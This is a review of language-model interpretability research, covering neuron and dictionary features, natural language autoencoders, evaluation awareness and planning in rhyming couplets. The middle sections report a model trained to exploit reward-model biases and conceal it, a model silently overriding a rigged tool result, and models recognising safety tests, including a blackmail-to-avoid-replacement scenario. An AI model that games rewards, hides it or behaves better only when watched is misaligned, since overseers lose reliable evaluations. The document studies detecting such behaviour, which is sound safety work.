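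Neurons are also difficult to analyze when a computation is distributed across many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that changing only a few neurons rarely disrupts a model's recall of a fact. Most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them. But selecting a group of neurons carries the same risk of fitting noise as selecting a group of features, and a large model can have millions of neurons to choose from.

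Older evidence also counts against using neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image model AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. But AlexNet is an old architecture, and Cammarata's results suggest that architecture matters a great deal.

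In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training.

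None of this work directly compares a well-tested neuron with a well-tested SAE feature for the same hypothesis on the same new prompts. A researcher with a candidate feature can make that comparison for one concept quite easily. If a neuron passes the same tests as the feature, the researcher can rule out the dictionary as a source of error. If no neuron passes, the concept may be spread over several neurons, or the dictionary may have fitted something the model doesn't use. Intervening on the feature in the original model can help distinguish these two explanations.

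### Turning activations into text and back

With every method so far, a researcher either chooses a concept or interprets a list of examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool from the Russian example, writes a description instead. It consists of two modified copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the text and produces a vector ĥ, which should match the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

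FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and an FVE of 1 is perfect.

This formula does not require z to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on their meaning rather than on a code hidden in the wording.

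The descriptions often contain false details. On a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about the theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The researchers could measure all this only for claims about the input text, and nobody has a comparable measure for claims about what the model believes or intends.

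An NLA can also add its own inferences, because its verbalizer is a whole language model that may have learned what usually goes with the content of an activation. A linear probe only calculates one weighted sum. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, objects that one can't trace a description to a particular part of the activation, and that the verbalizer may fabricate the thoughts someone wants to monitor.

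An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows why such checks matter. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed supposed biases of the reward models that score a model's answers during training, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover why the model behaved this way.

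Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. SAEs trained on the same generic text at the same layer didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for reward-model bias.

The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some information about the invented paper. It could have detected chocolate in the activation and added the explanation from its own weights. This is less likely because NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although their weights presumably contained the same information. That result fits earlier SAE work, which found features for reward-model bias only near the middle of the model.

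A different kind of method, such as an attribution graph, can check an NLA's description. In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. In an attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were active on the original question, and the model attended more strongly to them than to the tool's result. Both methods read the model's activations, but the graph also estimates influence on the answer, which an NLA can't do.

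Researchers can also use the descriptions to design interventions. In one toy test, the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of one token to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions to activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit changed only the description of the reward, so it's unlikely to have worked by promoting particular words. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't recur through the public interface.

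The compute required limits how widely researchers can use the method. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs. Describing 10,000 tokens requires generating about 5 million, so an NLA is better suited to examining selected passages than to monitoring everything a model does.

### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

This question matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing that they do.

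Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report on its testing before release, describes an early attempt to examine the model's internals. The researchers found representations related to tests and to fake or suspicious content, including SAE features. When they suppressed these representations during safety tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites this work as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

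The increase in misbehaviour is evidence that the model used something in these representations, but weaker evidence that it used the belief that someone was testing it. A representation of suspicious content could also help a model recognise a fraudulent request from a real user, and suppressing it would then make the model less careful in general. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could suppress the same features on harmful requests from real users. This should have little effect if the features concern only testing.

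In their audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an NLA description for each, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. On 186 descriptions, the judge agreed with the researchers 97% of the time. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, Opus declined without mentioning a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

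Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they checked whether the readings changed when its belief should have changed.

| Change | Predicted readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Higher on tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% on internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Higher or lower | As predicted on all six tests |
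| Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be noise |

On 7 of the 10 tests with readings above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. However, the 4% comes from only 2 of 50 coding sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged sessions were about designing tests, which suggests that the method can flag a session for its topic even when the model doesn't believe it is being tested. Readings only slightly above 5% are also weak evidence, because the judge checks 50 descriptions per transcript. If it wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one false alarm.

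The steering result is the least surprising. The researchers added a direction for "this is a test" at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the descriptions were likely to change. The result confirms that the NLA can detect the direction when it is present, but not that the model has it without steering.

Making prompts more realistic is a better test because it changes only the input. In one case, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted to identify it. But the rewrite also removes the exam format. GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, and the judge counted the description "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of a test. A model could recognise that style in a student's homework without believing that anyone was testing it.

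The NLA can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, its readings were lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of this, but even tokens next to the model's own statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a situation is real.

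The methods all indicate that models carry information that distinguishes many tests from ordinary use, often without writing about it. The Sonnet work also found that related information can affect behaviour, though in a different model. These results don't yet establish whether the information means "someone is testing me", "this situation is artificial" or "this looks like a benchmark". Comparing tests and real requests, each with and without the usual format of a test, could help to separate these meanings. A representation of being tested should follow the model's own judgement of whether it is in a test, even when the format suggests otherwise.

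Asking the model afterwards is an easy additional check, but the model may notice clues on rereading that it missed while responding, or it may not answer honestly. Researchers can also train an NLA's verbalizer to answer direct questions about an activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10%, and a question could prompt a plausible but invented answer.

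### Where the laboratories stand

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test on current models. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only when those fail. To test a hypothesis about one representation, that means trying a probe and a few well-chosen prompts before training a dictionary.

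Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Another is the need to investigate what models were "thinking" when they misbehaved. Lindsey reports that it has been difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but easier to turn activations into text. Anthropic now uses such tools in its production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

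## A full example: does a model represent a word before it writes it?

A language model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could pick a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before starting the line and choose the earlier words to lead up to it.

Both methods can produce the same line, but examining and changing the model's activations can distinguish them. If the model picks "rabbit" in advance, features for "rabbit" should be active before the line begins, and changing them at that point should alter both the last word and the words leading up to it. If it improvises, the same change should make no difference.

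### "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, combining features for sound and meaning at the end of the line. But when they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important parts of the circuit on the newline token before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later fed into features for saying "rabbit".

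The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. A feature that only made "green" the likely next word should have worked best just before the end of the line, so the model seems to use these features as a target for the whole line.

The features also affected the words in between. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

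In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" features, and the line ended in the matching word 70% of the time. Some of the lines they list as successes lead up to the word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but others hardly do, such as "who tried to be helpful and green". One "rabbit" line ends in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

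The 70% measures how well steering works, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked those features, or Haiku may not have planned ahead.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6 without a transcoder. At the newline, their natural language autoencoder produced descriptions that mentioned a rabbit. As in their even-number test, they then steered the model with an edited description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. Some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". The result comes from a different model, but it makes the Haiku finding less likely to be an artefact of one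 dictionary.

### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for saying that a model plans a word. The model must have an internal representation of the word that

1. causes it to write the word later, at some position after the next token (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning).

The first condition corresponds to the claim that the model uses the representation, and the second to the claim that the representation plays the named role. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and will continue with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this example meets only the first condition.

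A successful probe meets neither requirement. The researchers asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. The researchers then replaced those activations, at every layer, with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

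### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The study's simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and a model can't reliably choose the article without some information about the noun. The researchers collected 458 such descriptions, 353 for nouns that take "a" and 105 for nouns that take "an".

All five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, wrote "a" for more than 80% of the nouns that need it. The two smallest also wrote "a" for every noun that needs "an", while the largest got more than 80% of those right. Failing to work out the answer isn't the only reason small models make mistakes, since on a similar task with "is" and "are" they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

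To find planning features automatically, the researchers looked at the features active on the last token of the prompt, "is". They counted a feature if it promoted the planned word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. This rule depends on guessing the right word. If the researchers expected a different word and the model was about to write "an auditor", its "auditor" features wouldn't count.

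In a typical graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features activate features for saying the start of that word, which activate features for saying "an". The researchers calculated the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passed through the planning features. For nouns that take "an", this share was larger when the model chose the right article. It was never large, probably because most of the influence passes through features for saying an article, whether "a" or "an".

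They then changed the planning features in the model itself.

| Change | Nouns that take "an" | Nouns that take "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Set planning features to zero where the model was right | The correct article becomes less likely | Almost no effect |
| Multiply them by five where the model was wrong | The correct article becomes much more likely | Almost no effect |

As a control, they made the same changes to an equal number of random features active on the same token. Ablating these occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them didn't help. The control matched the number of features but not the size of the change to the residual stream, which weakens it. The result still makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would produce "an".

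Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got "an" wrong. These models had many planning features active when they were right and far fewer when they were wrong. They seem to have the connection from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun in time.

### Why the effect appears on "an"

"A" is much more common than "an", so a model with no information about the coming noun should write "a". Information about the noun matters most when the correct article is "an".

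The researchers reported changes in probability, which exaggerate the difference. Suppose "a" starts 3 logits ahead of "an", and planning features shift the balance by 5 logits towards the correct article. If these are the only two options, the probabilities of the correct article are as follows.

| Planned noun | With planning features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| "accountant" | 88% | 5% |
| "biologist" | 99.97% | 95% |

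The features contribute equally in both rows, yet removing them causes a drop of 83 percentage points in one and fewer than 5 in the other. A near-zero effect on "a" is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use its planning features there. Measuring logits would give a clearer answer. However, the graphs suggest a smaller role, since for nouns that take "a", slightly less influence passed through planning features when the model was right than when it was wrong.

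### The direct-effect test

The "accountant" feature might make "an" more likely without any planning. Its direction could happen to overlap with the output vector for "an", just as it overlaps with the one for "accountant". If a separate mechanism made both "a" and "an" more likely, this overlap would be enough for the model to choose "an".

To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but froze all other features at their original values. Suppose amplifying the "accountant" feature normally raises the logit for "an" by 1.8, with 0.3 coming directly from the feature's own direction and 1.5 from the features it activates. With those other features frozen, the logit rises by only 0.3.

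The effects became much weaker. Ablation did less harm, and amplification lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, such as those for saying "an". In a separate test, the researchers amplified planning features in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is further evidence that the noun features don't promote the article by themselves.

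A sceptic could also say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and that "an" is just the start of it. That is harder to believe for "there is 1 dog left", where amplifying features for the number 1 made "is" more likely.

Results in other languages were mixed. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, and which one is used depends on the noun. The researchers took ten sentences and replaced the planning features of one with those of another. The models switched to the measure word that matched the new features in about 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Qwen-3 seems to have learned to plan for some constructions but not others.

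### Couplets in Qwen-3

To test planning over a whole line, the researchers used 985 first lines on 43 topics, written by a larger Qwen-3 model. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel.

Its graphs looked mostly like improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features for an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound. When the researchers amplified these features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two words early.

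The rhyme sound was still present before the second line began, so it could have served as a plan. A rhyme with "stayed" typically involved one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d". At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The first condition therefore holds for the rhyme sound.

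To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from each original line and from the line written under steering, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both. Without steering, the model completed the lines written under steering with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. In the larger models, steering had changed the wording more than random sampling would, but the new wording didn't suit the new rhyme any better.

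This is good evidence against strong backward planning, but the test could miss a weak form of it. The steering stayed on while the model chose the last word, so it may have hidden any effect the preceding words had on that choice. Ending on a rhyme sound also takes less preparation than ending on a particular word, since many words rhyme with "stayed".

A few graphs did contain features for a particular word shortly before the model wrote it, such as a feature for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in children's stories, at most about 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the word and had wording adapted to fit it. Any such planning seems to cover short phrases.

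### Where the model keeps the rhyme

All these tests depend on transcoder features, which could have missed a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, avoided this dependence by replacing a model's whole activation at one token with the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activation at every layer.

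| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the newline, but the newline controlled the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui traced this control to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the newline. Replacing only what those heads copied produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer.

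The experiment used only five pairs of prompts. Replacing the newline also leaves the original rhyme word in place, so a model that normally uses both could still rhyme using the word alone. The low figures show that the newline doesn't determine the rhyme in those models, but they don't rule out that it contributes to a smaller degree.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the newline in models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole newline activation changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a feature for a particular word at the newline made that word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin had chosen features that promote a word directly, so this test couldn't find a feature that makes the model write a word only at the end of the line, as Haiku's features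 seem to do.

### Studies that found planning in small models

Two studies report planning in models where the Qwen-3 results would suggest little planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for first lines with another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma 3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's.

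Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by removing the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then having the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the models filled in the new rhyme almost as often as they restored the original rhyme in ordinary lines. The researchers conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan.

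This result seems to contradict the Qwen-3 study, but it comes from a test that is easier to pass. A model could pass by picking its rhyme only two words before the end, if it then wrote "day and the" and made "night" easy to guess. First lines that end in "pain" may also share a mood, and the steering vector would carry both the mood and the sound. The result is evidence that the wording suits the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the model planned the rhyme from the start of the line.

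They also steered the models between answers such as "eye" and "heart", which changed the choice of "a" or "an" in all 23. But a vector made from whole activations may contain information about the article itself, so without a direct-effect test, it isn't clear that the noun caused the change.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma 2 2B. To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to promote a later word, and suppressing the feature had to change the next token, remove the later word and change at least one token between the two. On the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features met these criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word.

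They also tested the model on 60 Python programming tasks and classified its behavior as planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one planning case, the model was about to sort pairs by their second element, which required "x[1]" later in the line. When they suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket early and left out the sorting rule.

The criteria are too permissive for some of these cases. If suppressing a feature makes the model write the program differently, the later word will often disappear whatever the feature represented. For a task about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. The model hadn't read what it had to find at that point, so the feature can't have represented a plan for that formula.

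### The verdict on each claim

The table applies the four claims from the second section. In this example, the last claim is that the model uses the representation to prepare for the word or rhyme.

| Model and task | Readable | Selective | Used | Used to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes, in about half of the poems | For the word, in any context | Yes | Yes, in the published examples |
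| Qwen-3 14B, articles | Yes | For the noun, in any context | Yes, for "an" | Yes, one word ahead |
| Qwen-3 4B and 8B, articles | Often | For the noun, in any context | Yes, when active | Sometimes |
| Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B, articles | Rarely | Unclear | Weak evidence | No, they always write "a" |
| Qwen-3 8B and 14B, couplets | Yes, the rhyme sound | Partly | Yes | Mostly not |
| Gemma 3 27B, couplets | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Probably, to some extent |
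| Gemma 2 2B, carrot couplet | Unclear | Not tested | Only just before the word | No |

Selectivity has the weakest support, because these studies didn't measure the features' precision and recall on ordinary text. A "rabbit" feature is also active when the model reads about rabbits. Its activity at the newline is evidence of a plan only because the word "rabbit" hasn't appeared yet.

### Why Haiku and Qwen-3 might differ

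Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma 3 27B relies on the newline while the larger Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it either. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the newline after it as one token, while Gemma 3 27B treats them as two, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also use two tokens and show no effect at the newline.

A more important difference may be that Haiku had features for particular words, while Qwen-3 mostly had features for sounds. A model that represents only a sound has no particular word to build the line around, which could explain why steering changes Qwen-3's rhyme without making the rest of the line fit it.

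The dictionaries also differ, and Qwen-3's may lack features for planned words, although that can't explain why replacing the whole newline activation had so little effect. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder can skip intermediate steps, so the path from "rabbit" to the end of the line may be less direct than it appears in its graph.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the tests. Lindsey and colleagues showed that Haiku's wording changed to suit the new word in selected examples, while the Qwen-3 researchers measured this over many couplets. Haiku might score lower on the same measure.

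Training is another possible cause. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that in ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still sees the correct "an" in the training text before it has to predict the noun. A model that learns from its own outputs, as in some reinforcement learning, has to continue from its own mistakes, so it benefits more from planning. Running the couplet test on one model before and after such training would show whether the training makes a difference.
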